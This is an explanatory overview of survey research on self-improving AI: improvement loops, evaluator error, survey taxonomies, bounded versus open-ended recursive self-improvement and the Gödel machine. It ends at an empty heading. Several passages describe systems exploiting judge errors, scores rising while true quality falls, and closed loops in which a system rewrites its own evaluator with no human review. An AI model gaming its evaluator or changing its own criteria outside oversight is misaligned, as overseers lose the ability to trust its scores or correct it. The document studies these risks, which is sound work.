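# Self-improving AI in the survey literature

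## What self-improvement means for an AI system

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence is a process in which an AI system helps to produce a better version of its outputs or of itself, where some evaluator defines "better". This definition comes nearly word for word from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a preprint that surveys 1,250 papers. It covers both a chatbot that corrects a mistake in its own draft and a hypothetical system that designs and trains its own successor. People have speculated about systems that build their successors for sixty years, but most recent research is much closer to the chatbot example.

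### Models, agents and harnesses

Most of these systems contain a language model, a program that computes what text is likely to follow a given text. By repeating this operation, it can produce essays, proofs and computer programs. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers inside the model, usually billions of them. Developers set the weights by training, in which an optimisation procedure compares the model's output with a target and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. The weights normally stay fixed when people use the finished model, so answering questions does not change it.

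Reinforcement learning trains a model without target text, using only a score for each attempt. The model produces several attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the work on self-improvement concerns where that score comes from.

An agent is a model run in a loop rather than called once. Software shows the model the state of a task, the model outputs an action such as running a program or opening a file, and the software carries out the action and shows the model the result. The loop repeats until a stopping condition is met. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the prompts, tool definitions, memory, library of reusable skills, and control code. Unlike the model's weights, the harness is text and code that a person can read, and the agent can edit it if the developers allow it. The task instructions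 in *RSI-Env* (2026), an environment for experiments on self-improving agents, treat the agent as a "model-harness pair" and allow it to train the model, modify the harness, or do both.

### The improvement loop

Nearly every method in the literature repeats the same three steps.

1. Propose: an improver, the part of the system that suggests changes, produces a candidate. The candidate may be a new answer, a new prompt or a new set of weights.
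2. Evaluate: an evaluator turns the candidate into a quality signal, often a number.
3. Retain: a promotion rule compares the candidate with the current version and keeps one of them. Then the loop returns to the first step, until it reaches a target or runs out of budget.

Suppose a user wants a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and supplies three tests. The function should return 5 for [5], 2 for [3, 1, 2], and 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. The model's first attempt sorts the list and returns the middle item. It passes the first two tests but returns 3 for the last list, which has no single middle item. The harness adds the failure (expected 2.5, got 3) to the model's next prompt. The second attempt averages the two middle items when the list has an even length. It passes all three tests and replaces the first version, and the loop stops.

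Coding tools do this routinely. Researchers also favor these cases because programs can be run and tests pass or fail, which makes code the area where the signal is "cheapest and sharpest", according to the July 2026 survey.

Typically, one model both solves the task and proposes the changes. In other systems these jobs are separate, as when one program rewrites the prompts of an agent that answers customers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review about robots, calls the two roles learner and improver. The distinction matters because a loop can make the learner much better while leaving the improver unchanged. After a hundred rounds, the customer-service agent may be excellent even though the program rewriting its prompts is no better at proposing changes than when it started. When the learner and improver share one set of weights, updating the learner also changes the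 improver, but the learner's score alone is not enough to tell whether the improver got better.

### What persists afterwards

The repair changed only the median function in the user's file. The model's weights and harness are the same, so if another user asks for a median function, the model is about as likely to mishandle lists of even length as it was before.

Now suppose that the agent also writes a note into its memory, telling it to check lists of even length, and that the harness loads the note into later prompts. This change lasts beyond the task, and a person can read, correct or delete the note. The note can also be used with a different model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) shows this on a larger scale. An automated process revised the harness of a research agent called AIDE, using Gemini 3 Flash as the model while it selected among versions. The researchers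 then tested the starting and final harnesses with two more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems in algorithm design, the final harness did better with all three models (ten tasks, ten runs of each). On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the gains were smaller, and with Fable 5 the score stayed within one standard error of the starting harness's score. So harness improvements can carry over to a model that played no part in selecting them, though Fable 5, the strongest model, got no clear benefit on MLE-Bench.

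The remaining possibility is to change the weights. A developer could collect thousands of repaired functions and train the model on them. Every product that uses the model then gets the corrected habit, and there is no note that anyone can read or delete.

The July 2026 survey orders methods of improvement during use by how long their results last. Revised answers "evaporate when the episode ends". The effects of test-time training, which updates weights during use, last about a session. Changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely.

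Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, an October 2026 preprint and census of the evidence in 114 studies, separate task-local corrections from persistent changes and point out that keeping a change does not establish that it improves later work. A note telling the agent always to find the median by averaging the two central items would persist just as well as a correct one, but it would fail on every list of odd length.

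Some researchers would not count repairing a single function as self-improvement. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires autonomy and continuity. Autonomy means that the process runs without continuing human annotation or correction, although it may use other models, verifiers or automated evaluators. Continuity means that outputs or experience from one stage feed the next, so that progress is cumulative. A single repaired function does not meet the continuity requirement, but the paper's framework does include refining answers as one stage of a longer cycle that also involves gathering data and updating the model. The disagreement is therefore about where to draw the boundary. The wider definition has the advantage of including every system somebody has described as self-improving, while leaving how much improvement persists to be judged case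 by case.

### Why "better" refers to an evaluator

The three tests in the median example are the loop's only basis for choosing the second function over the first, and different tests could lead it to keep a different function. For instance, none of the three covers an empty list, and the second function crashes on one if it goes straight to the two central items. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wanted, which the tests don't specify.

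The October 2026 census contains a simple way of writing this down. Let u(c) be the true quality of a candidate c, meaning its expected score on the tasks that somebody actually cares about. Let r(c) be the score it receives inside the loop. Then

r(c) = u(c) + e(c),

where e(c) is the evaluator's error on that candidate. The promotion rule has access only to r. A candidate can therefore win because it is good or because the evaluator errs in its favour, and from inside the loop these look alike. Running more rounds does not remove the difficulty, since each round applies the same rule to the same kind of score.

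Evaluators differ greatly in what their approval guarantees. A verifier is an evaluator with a soundness guarantee. When a bug-free proof checker accepts a formal proof, for example, the theorem follows from the axioms, however strange the proof or the program that wrote it. A judge is a learned or prompted model used as an evaluator, without such a guarantee. Examples are a language model that picks the better of two essays and a reward model trained to output a score, often from records of human preferences. Judges are useful for essays, conversations and research proposals, for which no proof checker exists. However, they make mistakes, and a system optimised against a judge may come to exploit those mistakes.

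The test suite in the example runs the code, so its results on the three lists are facts rather than opinions, but they don't guarantee that the code is correct on other lists. In the words of the July 2026 survey, "passing tests underdetermines correctness". A verifier guarantees only the property that somebody specified, so it accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

For this reason researchers try to separate two kinds of evaluation. The development signal is the score that guides choices inside the loop, while an audit is an evaluation that played no part in those choices. For example, a colleague could audit the finished function by trying it on twenty more lists that the model had never seen. The two kinds of evaluation can give very different results. In a robotics study included in the October 2026 census, changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the target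 task never succeeded. Some checks barely measure quality at all. When an agent in *RSI-Env* submits a replacement for itself, the environment can confirm that the replacement loads and produces output. The task instructions include a warning that this shows only that the replacement runs, not whether it is more capable.

### From speculation to a crowded field

The idea is much older than language models. According to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the statistician I. J. Good described it in 1959 and named it the "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could do the same. The abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*,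 leaves open how they would do it ("who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"). Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that many people have since questioned this. Yudkowsky saw the open question as how much further improvement a system gets from reinvesting the improvement it already has.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives a formal design for a self-improving program that rewrites its own code only after proving the rewrite useful. Nobody has built a full one. Working self-improvement loops arrived with language models, and they require much less than proof. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) trains a model on those of its own worked solutions that reach the right answer. In Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, models criticise and revise their own output. Voyager, from the same year,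 is an agent that builds up a store of reusable skills. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024), a single model both writes the responses and grades them for training.

Since then the number of papers has risen rapidly. In the July 2026 survey, 74% of the 1,250 papers date from 2026, but that figure may overstate the growth. Chen, Wang and Qu first gathered 871 papers by searching the preprint server arXiv for seven topics, then added 379 on topics the first search had missed, and the way they built the second batch skews it towards recent work. They therefore measure growth on the first batch alone, where the count rises from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Even this curve is probably too steep, because limits on how many results each query returned favour recent and busy topics, but it would be hard to explain such a large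 rise by sampling alone.

A count using a different method supports the same conclusion. For the October 2026 census, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched arXiv titles and abstracts for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, up to 17 October 2026. They found 173 records, including 153 from 2026, of which 106 date from 1 September onwards. Such a search also picks up papers that use the phrase because it is fashionable. Of the 114 studies that qualified for the census, 24 mention recursive self-improvement only as motivation and do not apply the term to their own system.

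### The trouble with the "self-" words

Methods in this field have names such as self-refine, self-reward, self-play and self-evolve. Each name refers to a mechanism rather than a degree of self-improvement, and covers projects with very different ambitions.

"Self-refine" is the most modest of these terms. It usually means that a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it, without changing its weights or keeping anything for later use. "Self-reward" is used less consistently. In Yuan and colleagues' work, the model's grades are used in its training, which changes its weights for all later uses, including later grading. In SQL-o1, a system that writes database queries, self-reward means scoring candidate queries during a search to help pick a good one.

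"Self-play" has at least three senses in the July 2026 survey. SPIN trains a model against its own previous version. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the model starts with no human-written tasks and both invents and solves the problems. CoSPlay improves a batch of programs and a batch of tests against each other while working on a request, without this kind of training. The system takes over the choice of what to practise only in the second sense, which is a much bigger step than the shared name suggests.

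Even the surveys use "self-evolve" in conflicting ways. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reserves self-evolution for changes that a system generates from experience and retains for later use, and it reserves "recursive self-improvement" for cases where the improver itself is revised. The July 2026 survey's category "deployment-time self-evolution" includes systems that simply revise their answers and retain nothing. The median function would count as self-evolution under only one of these usages.

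## How recent surveys classify the methods

Surveys of self-improving AI classify methods by features such as which part of the system changes, at what stage it changes, or how much human supervision it has. They cannot classify methods by name because terms such as "self-play" and "self-evolve" have several meanings. The choice of feature determines which systems count as self-improving, and therefore how large and advanced the field looks.

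### The July 2026 survey's grid

Chen, Wang and Qu classify methods along two axes. The first, what the system improves, has four categories. Deployment-time self-evolution covers improvements a system makes while in use, whether to its answers, its harness or weights that it adjusts for a single query. Training-time self-iteration covers systems that generate data, rewards or teaching signals for updating their own weights in a separate training phase. Self-evaluation covers improvements to the evaluator, as when a judge learns to grade more accurately. Auto Research covers systems that do AI research, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments and discovering algorithms. Papers on theory, limits and safety form a separate group outside the two axes.

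| Category | Main topics | Papers | Share posted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment-time self-evolution | Output refinement, test-time training, harness and skill evolution | 393 | 74% |
| Training-time self-iteration | Self-generated rewards, training on the model's own reasoning, self-distillation, self-play | 340 | 69% |
| Self-evaluation | Judges, reward models, verifiers, grading rubrics | 318 | 82% |
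| Auto Research | AI scientists, evolutionary search for programs | 139 | 76% |
| Foundations, limits and safety | Theory, limits, safety | 60 | 57% |

The second axis is loop closure, which concerns who validates an improvement. It has three degrees:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person reviews each change.
- Human-on-the-loop: an automatic signal, such as a test result, drives the loop, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy.
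- Closed loop: the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

Any of these loops could produce the median function from the previous section. If the user reads and approves every attempt, the loop is human-in-the-loop. If the harness uses the tests to choose among attempts and the user only inspects the finished function, it is human-on-the-loop. If the harness puts the function into a live product as soon as the tests pass, without anyone inspecting it, the loop is closed.

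Chen, Wang and Qu give no counts for the cells, but they place nearly all the work in the human-on-the-loop row and describe the closed-loop row as sparse throughout, especially for Auto Research. They consider the cell that combines self-evaluation with a closed loop the most consequential, because a system there would rewrite its own definition of "better" with nobody checking. In that cell, bounded improvement, which relies on a fixed external evaluator, gradually becomes open-ended.

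However, the crowding in the middle row is an impression from reading the papers rather than a measurement, because the survey's procedure assigns each paper to a category but not to a degree of loop closure. The row's definition also helps to fill it. A researcher who lets a reward model drive training for a week and then reads the benchmark scores is auditing outcomes, and somebody reads the results of almost every published experiment.

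The survey also uses "closed" to mean both without human review and without external checks. Chen, Wang and Qu describe the field's shift from pure self-critique to critique backed by external checks, such as running the code, as a move from closed loops to human-on-the-loop ones. But a loop can run tests without a person watching. A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran several rounds of training on a 30-billion-parameter model over multiple weeks, had no human in the loop, yet according to the October 2026 census, it used scores from a public leaderboard. A single axis cannot record both the absence of human review and the use of outside evidence.

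### Other ways to divide the field

Some surveys classify methods by their stage in a cycle. The earliest discussed here is *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao and colleagues, 2024), which the October 2026 census summarises as a cycle from acquiring experience to evaluation. Yang and colleagues describe Tao's survey as focused on self-training and reinforcement learning. Their own overview, from March 2026, uses a longer cycle in which a model acquires data, selects the useful part, updates its weights on it, and refines its answers during use, while an automatic evaluation layer monitors every stage. They divide data acquisition into filtering existing text, interacting with an environment, and generating new examples. Such a scheme shows where a method fits in a model's development, though many methods span several stages.

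Other surveys start from the part that changes. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time t as

A(t) = (θ(t), Σ(t)),

where θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for its scaffold, their word for the harness. Improvement changes one or the other. They subdivide changes to the weights by the signal behind them: examples the agent writes, judgements it makes, or experience it gathers from an environment. They subdivide changes to the scaffold by component: prompts, memory, tools, or the whole scaffold. The main division has practical consequences, since weight updates are usually slower and more expensive but spread across many tasks, while scaffold changes are faster and easier to reverse.

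*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods by what evolves (the model, context, tools or architecture), when (during a task or between tasks), how (through rewards, imitation or populations of agents), and where (in general use or in a domain such as medicine). *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Hao Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies them by six update objects, according to the October 2026 census, and adds a protocol for testing whether improvement is real.

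A few schemes rank systems by level. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) has five, modelled on the levels used for driving automation:

- L1: people make every change.
- L2: the system suggests changes, and people validate and apply them.
- L3: the system proposes, applies and validates changes, but the mechanism that governs this process stays fixed.
- L4: the system can also rewrite that mechanism, within a bounded domain.
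- L5: the same ability transfers across broad and changing domains.

Formally, x(t+1) = Imp(t)[x(t)], where x is the complete state of the system and Imp is its improvement mechanism. At L4 and L5, Imp is itself part of the state that changes. The name of L4, "bounded recursive self-improvement", can be confusing because "bounded" refers here to the range of tasks, but in the July 2026 survey it refers to the fixed evaluator.

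*Diving into Reliable Self-Evolving Agents* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also has five levels, L0 to L4, but they measure something different, so the two sets of numbers are not interchangeable. According to the October 2026 census, these levels run from changes in outputs to changes in evaluation criteria, and each has a suitable audit. The census itself distinguishes four kinds of change. It keeps task-local corrections and persistent changes, and adds structural changes to the improver and changes to the criterion of success. One study can make several kinds of change.

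*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a 2026 roadmap, defines its own levels of autonomy. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that these levels describe a different aspect of improvement from the strength of the evidence for it. A high level is easily mistaken for strong evidence, but a system that freely rewrites its improver may make it worse.

Two surveys on "AI for AI" focus on how much of the improvement process current systems can handle. According to the census, *A Survey on AI for AI* (Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates refinement of a single task from lasting self-improvement, and reserves "recursive" for systems that also become better at making further improvements. *AI4AI Survey* (Kai Wu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) organizes the field around benchmarks, models and harnesses, and examines how far a system can reliably take an improvement from idea to verified result. It finds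 that AI systems increasingly excel at planning, coding and experiments, while people still largely set the goals and decide what counts as progress. It also finds that strong performance on separate components rarely produces reliable improvement from start to finish, a problem it calls the "composition gap".

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, argue that any single label hides too much. Two methods may both revise an agent's code and still differ in who proposes the changes, how they reuse earlier versions, and what feedback decides which changes survive. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe each method by nine design choices:

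- what changes
- who writes the change
- how new versions descend from old ones
- whether improvement happens before use, during use or both
- how often updates occur
- how widely the result should apply
- where feedback comes from
- what form the feedback takes
- which rule decides acceptance

The nine labels are meant to help researchers find combinations that no existing method uses, but they make it hard to tell quickly how advanced a system is.

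### Three systems under six schemes

Self-Refine has a model revise its answers without changing the model's weights, while STaR trains a model on its own correct solutions. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that edits its own program. It keeps an archive of versions, picks one, modifies its code to produce a new version, and tests the new version on coding benchmarks.

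Chen, Wang and Qu classify all three systems in their survey, and Zhou and colleagues classify the Darwin Gödel Machine in theirs. The other entries below come from applying each scheme's definitions, and some are debatable.

| Scheme | Self-Refine | STaR | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 survey | Deployment-time | Training-time | Deployment-time |
| Yang and colleagues | Inference refinement | Data acquisition, selection and model optimisation | Closest to inference refinement |
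| Ren and colleagues | Outside the formal definition | Model improvement | Scaffold improvement |
| Gao and colleagues | At most "proto-evolution" | Change to the model | Change to tools and architecture |
| Zhou and colleagues | Task execution, not self-improvement | Change to weights | Change to harness code, made offline |
| *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* | L1 | L3 | L3 or L4 |

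STaR is fairly easy to classify because it makes lasting changes to the model's weights and leaves the training procedure the same. The schemes disagree most about Self-Refine. Chen, Wang and Qu call refinement during use "bounded self-improvement in its purest form". Ren and colleagues require a durable change to the weights or scaffold, which Self-Refine does not make. But their historical chapter describes revising plans and prompts on the fly as "short-horizon self-improvement", which is not entirely consistent with that requirement. On the scale from L1 to L5, Self-Refine would fall at the lowest level, for systems that run in a fixed form.

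The largest single thread in the July 2026 corpus is self-critique and self-verification for text and reasoning. Much of this work leaves the system unchanged, so the stricter definitions would exclude it. Those definitions seem better suited to studying whether improvements compound, because a system that keeps nothing starts each new task from the same place. The wider definition is better suited to studying feedback, since a model that cannot reliably fix one answer has few improvements worth keeping.

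Chen, Wang and Qu file the Darwin Gödel Machine under deployment, while Zhou and colleagues class it as offline because it searches for better code before anyone evaluates or deploys the result. Zhou and colleagues seem right about the timing. The first axis of Chen, Wang and Qu's July 2026 survey is supposed to record what improves, but two of its four categories are named for when improvement happens. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls under deployment because it changes a harness, and that category covers harness changes whenever they occur. Test-time training poses the opposite problem because it changes weights during use, and Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that it straddles their first two categories.

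Its level is uncertain too. The agent that solves coding tasks also edits the code, so getting better at coding may also make it better at making improvements, which points to L4. But the agent does not rewrite the procedure for testing children and admitting them to the archive. If that procedure is regarded as the improvement mechanism, the level would be L3.

### How Chen, Wang and Qu built their corpus

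The counts in the July 2026 survey depend on how the papers were found and sorted. The first 871 papers came from searches for self-refinement, self-rewarding training, automated AI research, self-modifying agents, the discovery of code and algorithms, theory and safety, and loops that use self-generated data.

Chen, Wang and Qu then assigned papers to categories with default rules for each topic and keyword rules for titles and abstracts. The rules moved 89 of the 871 papers out of their default category. They corrected three more errors while writing but may have missed others. They published every assignment so that others can check it, but a single annotator did the classification and the corrections, and nobody has measured how often a second reader would agree.

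The October 2026 census gives some reason to want that second reader. Chen, Zhu and Zheng first coded the full text of each study with help from a language model, then had a person independently code a random sample. Errors were far more frequent in the first pass than in the human coding. Judging experimental design, as they did, is harder than choosing among five categories, so their error rate may not apply here, but abstracts also give an annotator less information than full texts.

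The 379 papers that Chen, Wang and Qu added later also distort the counts. They searched specifically for evaluation methods, test-time training, and self-play without human data because these topics are prominent in their grid. Roughly 54 of the 379 papers are only peripherally related; the survey includes them in its totals but cites none as evidence. The figure of 318 for self-evaluation therefore partly reflects this targeted search, and Chen, Wang and Qu warn against treating the proportions as the composition of the field.

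Some of the unevenness remains within the first batch. Work on deployment and training dominates every quarter, Auto Research is two to three times smaller, and foundations are smallest by far. Chen, Wang and Qu offer several hypotheses to explain this, but the corpus is not enough to distinguish between them. One is that results in code and mathematics are easy to check, so experiments can be published quickly. Another is that refining answers requires only paid access to a model, while automated research may require a laboratory's computers. They also suggest that many researchers adopt a method once it is easy to copy, and that benchmarks and product plans offer little reward for theory.

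The most serious gap is AI companies' internal work, which is probably the most advanced of its kind but is visible only through what they publish. If a company ran closed loops and published nothing, the closed-loop row would look just as sparse as it does now. The corpus can therefore support a claim about public research, but not about the most advanced systems. Citation counts also cannot show which papers matter, because the median paper was only months old.

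### Did earlier surveys cover only single slices?

Chen, Wang and Qu justify their survey partly by writing that existing surveys "cover single slices" of the field. Their two examples fit that description. One covers on-policy distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs under a teacher's guidance, and the other covers tree search and reward design.

The overview by Yang and colleagues does not fit this classification. It appeared four months earlier and covers data generation, training, refinement during use and automatic evaluation, which include much of the first three categories. It also discusses future models that manage their own development. Gao and colleagues cover changes to models, memory, tools and architecture, both during tasks and between them. They discuss evaluation mainly in terms of metrics and benchmarks, but stress that evaluation and agents should evolve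 together.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues make automated research a main division or classify methods by who validates the changes. Yang and colleagues require the loop to run without continuing human supervision, so their definition doesn't allow for degrees of autonomy. Gao and colleagues allow degrees, from "proto-evolution" to fully autonomous "strong self-evolution", but this range combines several kinds of autonomy. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* later separated them by who proposes a change, who applies it and who validates it. This is more informative than knowing only whether the loop is closed, since a system may write and install its own changes while a person still decides whether they worked.

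### What the grid cannot show

Chen, Wang and Qu name two things that their grid leaves out. One is whether the objective is still the right one. The grid's two axes record only what improves and who checks it against the current criterion. Even under careful human audit, a coding agent could become steadily better at a benchmark that no longer resembles the work its users need, and its place on the grid would not change.

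The grid also does not show how a single system develops over time. A system that improves its answers, then its evaluator, then its research methods would occupy three cells, as if it were three unrelated systems. Some systems occupy several cells at once, such as MASS, in which one model solves tasks, evaluates results and proposes improvements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that MASS's results over two cycles therefore combine changes to all three roles, which makes it hard to tell which change produced the gain.

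The closest evidence on development over time is negative. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), discussed in the July 2026 survey, studied pipelines that repeatedly retrain a model on preference data. The model could keep what it had learned while the pipeline accumulated no knowledge of how to run the next round of training. They call this failure "scientific amnesia".

Chen, Wang and Qu decided against a third axis because they knew of no measurements for it, but they proposed some. One is whether a system abandons a line of work while its score is still rising, and whether that decision turns out to be right. Another is how much evidence a system needs before it gives up an objective that a change in its environment has made obsolete. Researchers could test this by giving systems deliberately outdated objectives and scoring them on whether they detect the problem. Chen, Wang and Qu wrote that,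 as of July 2026, such a benchmark could be built but did not exist.

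## Bounded improvement and open-ended recursive improvement

Chen, Wang and Qu built their July 2026 survey around the difference between two kinds of improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system "against a fixed, external evaluator" and is "convergent and evaluable". Open-ended recursive self-improvement (RSI) changes both the system and "the criteria or machinery of improvement itself". It has no fixed reference point outside the loop and is "divergent in principle". A coding agent that edits its own prompts to pass a fixed test suite is bounded. It would be open-ended if it could also rewrite the tests and the program that proposes the edits, with nothing outside the loop to hold it to its original purpose.

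Many systems fall between bounded and open-ended improvement because each definition combines several conditions. The machinery generates changes, which are kept or discarded according to the criteria. Elsewhere, Chen, Wang and Qu describe open-ended RSI as "closed loops that also modify their own evaluators". This description adds the absence of human review as a condition and omits the machinery.

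### Three questions in one definition

The definitions run together three questions:

- Does a person validate the changes?
- Does the evaluator change?
- Does the improver get better at improving?

Each of these questions has a different kind of answer for A-Evolve-Training, the system that trained a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks. No person validated its changes. Partway through, its development score kept reaching new highs while its results on an external target stayed flat. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, the system responded by changing its search policy so that a high development score counted against a candidate. This changed its working evaluator but not the external target. The new policy may also have made the system a better improver, but the final result can't show whether it did, because the model had changed too.

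Other combinations are easy to construct. A company could let an evaluator rewrite its own grading rules while a person approves every revision. Or it could let a program that rewrites prompts also rewrite its own instructions, and use a fixed test to decide which changes to keep. That program might become much better at making improvements without changing the evaluator.

### Does bounded improvement converge?

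Suppose that a fixed evaluator E has a maximum value M, and that a loop keeps a change only if the change raises E. If x(t) is the version of the system after round t, then

E(x(0)) ≤ E(x(1)) ≤ E(x(2)) ≤ … ≤ M.

Because the scores never fall and never exceed the ceiling M, they converge to a limit. The total gain is at most M − E(x(0)). An agent that starts at 60% on a benchmark can gain at most 40 points, however many rounds it runs, so its gains per round must eventually shrink towards zero.

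A fixed evaluator does not guarantee that a loop converges, because its scores may have no maximum and the loop may keep changes that don't help. For example, an evaluator that counts the distinct theorems a system has proved is fixed, but its scores could rise forever. Many training methods also keep changes without checking that they help. Reinforcement learning typically adjusts the weights after each batch of attempts without first testing whether the new weights are better. Lin, whose work Chen, Wang and Qu discuss, trained models to write code using a simple, checkable pass-or-fail reward. The success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero.

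Even where the argument holds, convergence means less than the word suggests. The limit may lie far below M, as when every small edit to a program makes it worse and only a complete redesign would help. It is also a limit of the score, not of true quality. Suppose a judge rewards long essays. Over several rounds, the score could rise from 70 to 77 and level off, as the argument predicts, while true quality falls from 70 to 65 and the judge's error grows from 0 to 12.

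Self-improvement that converges can still produce large gains. In self-play at a board game, a program plays against versions of itself, and fixed rules decide who wins. Suppose that each version beats the one before it in 55% of games. Under the standard Elo model of playing strength, the version after twenty such steps would beat the first in about 98% of games. Programs trained by self-play already far surpass people at chess and Go. There is still a ceiling, however. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that checkers has a complete solution, which leaves no room for better play.

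Recursive improvement can continue indefinitely even when the criterion is fixed. Yampolskiy describes a formal definition by Mahoney, who represents a goal as a fixed function G that assigns a number to each output. A program is recursively self-improving with respect to G if it outputs a successor that does better on G, which outputs a still better one, and so on without end. Under the July 2026 definitions, such a sequence counts as bounded because its criterion is fixed, but as open-ended because it does not converge.

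### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful, also fits neither bounded nor open-ended improvement well.

1. The designers install a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. They also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, what they know of the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for what the machine should maximise.
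2. While the solver works, the searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof about it.
3. The searcher looks for a proof of one kind of statement, the target theorem. It states that switching to this rewrite gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
4. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

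A typical utility function is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)],

where r is the reward at each time step, T is the last step, and E[…] here means the expected value. The target theorem then has the form

u(switch now) > u(do not switch).

The right-hand side includes everything the machine might gain by continuing to search. If waiting for a better rewrite would be worth more, the theorem is false, and a sound proof system will not prove it. Schmidhuber uses this to show that, if the machine's axioms are consistent, any rewrite it makes is globally optimal relative to its resources and its initial way of searching.

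The proof doesn't need to calculate either utility. If a rewrite would double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, for example, the machine only has to prove that this will save more time over a long life than the moment the edit takes. It also doesn't need a separate proof that later rewrites will go well, because the utility of switching already includes the consequences of whatever the new software does next.

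To keep these guarantees, the machine must skip every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Some may be impossible to prove, since the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. With limited time, the machine also misses improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

The machine is hard to classify because it can change all of its improvement machinery, yet a criterion still governs every change. Even the criterion can change, since the machine may replace its own utility function, but only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one. The rewards come from outside, but the formula that adds them up sits in memory that the machine can edit, so it is debatable whether this counts as a "fixed, external evaluator". If the machine's life is finite and each reward has an upper limit, its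 total reward is also limited, even though it can modify any part of its software.

The machine also need not become better at improving itself. Schmidhuber considers an environment in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. In that environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This rewrite is provably useful, but afterwards the machine can no longer improve itself.

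### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels. Self-modification changes a program's code without making it better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. Weak self-improvement raises performance but is unlikely to produce a fundamentally more capable algorithm. One example is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate solutions and keeps the best. Its gains are large at first, then become smaller and rarer. Strong self-improvement, the only level Yampolskiy calls recursive, requires that the system "gets better at getting better". Designing a faster kind of memory could qualify, but buying more memory does not, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself.

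Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call the upper two levels weak and strong RSI, and distinguish them by whether the improvement mechanism has itself improved. They place nearly all current language models and agents at the weak level and say no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one. Their term "weak RSI" can be confusing because it applies "recursive" to systems that Yampolskiy's definition excludes.

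Yampolskiy also expects a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns and make ever larger improvements. But a system can get better at improving itself and still face diminishing returns, as one of his own examples shows. A program that makes other programs faster can be run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, for a total of about 24%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain.

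Ye and colleagues require less for recursion. A system must also become better at making further improvements, but this ability need not grow ever faster or forever. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines this idea more exactly. A system achieves positive "recursive gain" when the successor it helps to build needs less work for a comparable further improvement, or can make a larger one with the same resources and information. These gains must continue along a sequence of systems to count as recursive self-improvement.

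This definition separates recursive gain from speed. A laboratory that doubles its number of computers may progress faster even if each improvement takes more work than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* cites the economists Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Progress that accelerates over calendar time is therefore weak evidence that the improver has become more effective.

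A better improver may not be better at improving itself. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), an improver uses a record of failures to produce a procedure for training the system. The paper distinguishes whether the new procedure teaches better from whether the improved improver can produce a better version of itself, which it calls recursion. An improver could learn to write excellent lessons for robots that drop cups without being able to revise its own method of writing lessons. To pass the paper's test for recursion, a successor must do better than its parent, so a self-revision that changes nothing fails.

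*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses a broader category, "recursive development", which covers changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates, whether or not those changes help. This breadth is sensible for studying safety, since a harmful change to the update procedure can matter as much as a useful one, but it makes the category too broad to serve as evidence of growing capacity. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that an editable improver is not necessarily a more effective one. To find out whether the improver got better, researchers need to compare the old and new versions on the same starting system with the same budget.

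### Borderline cases

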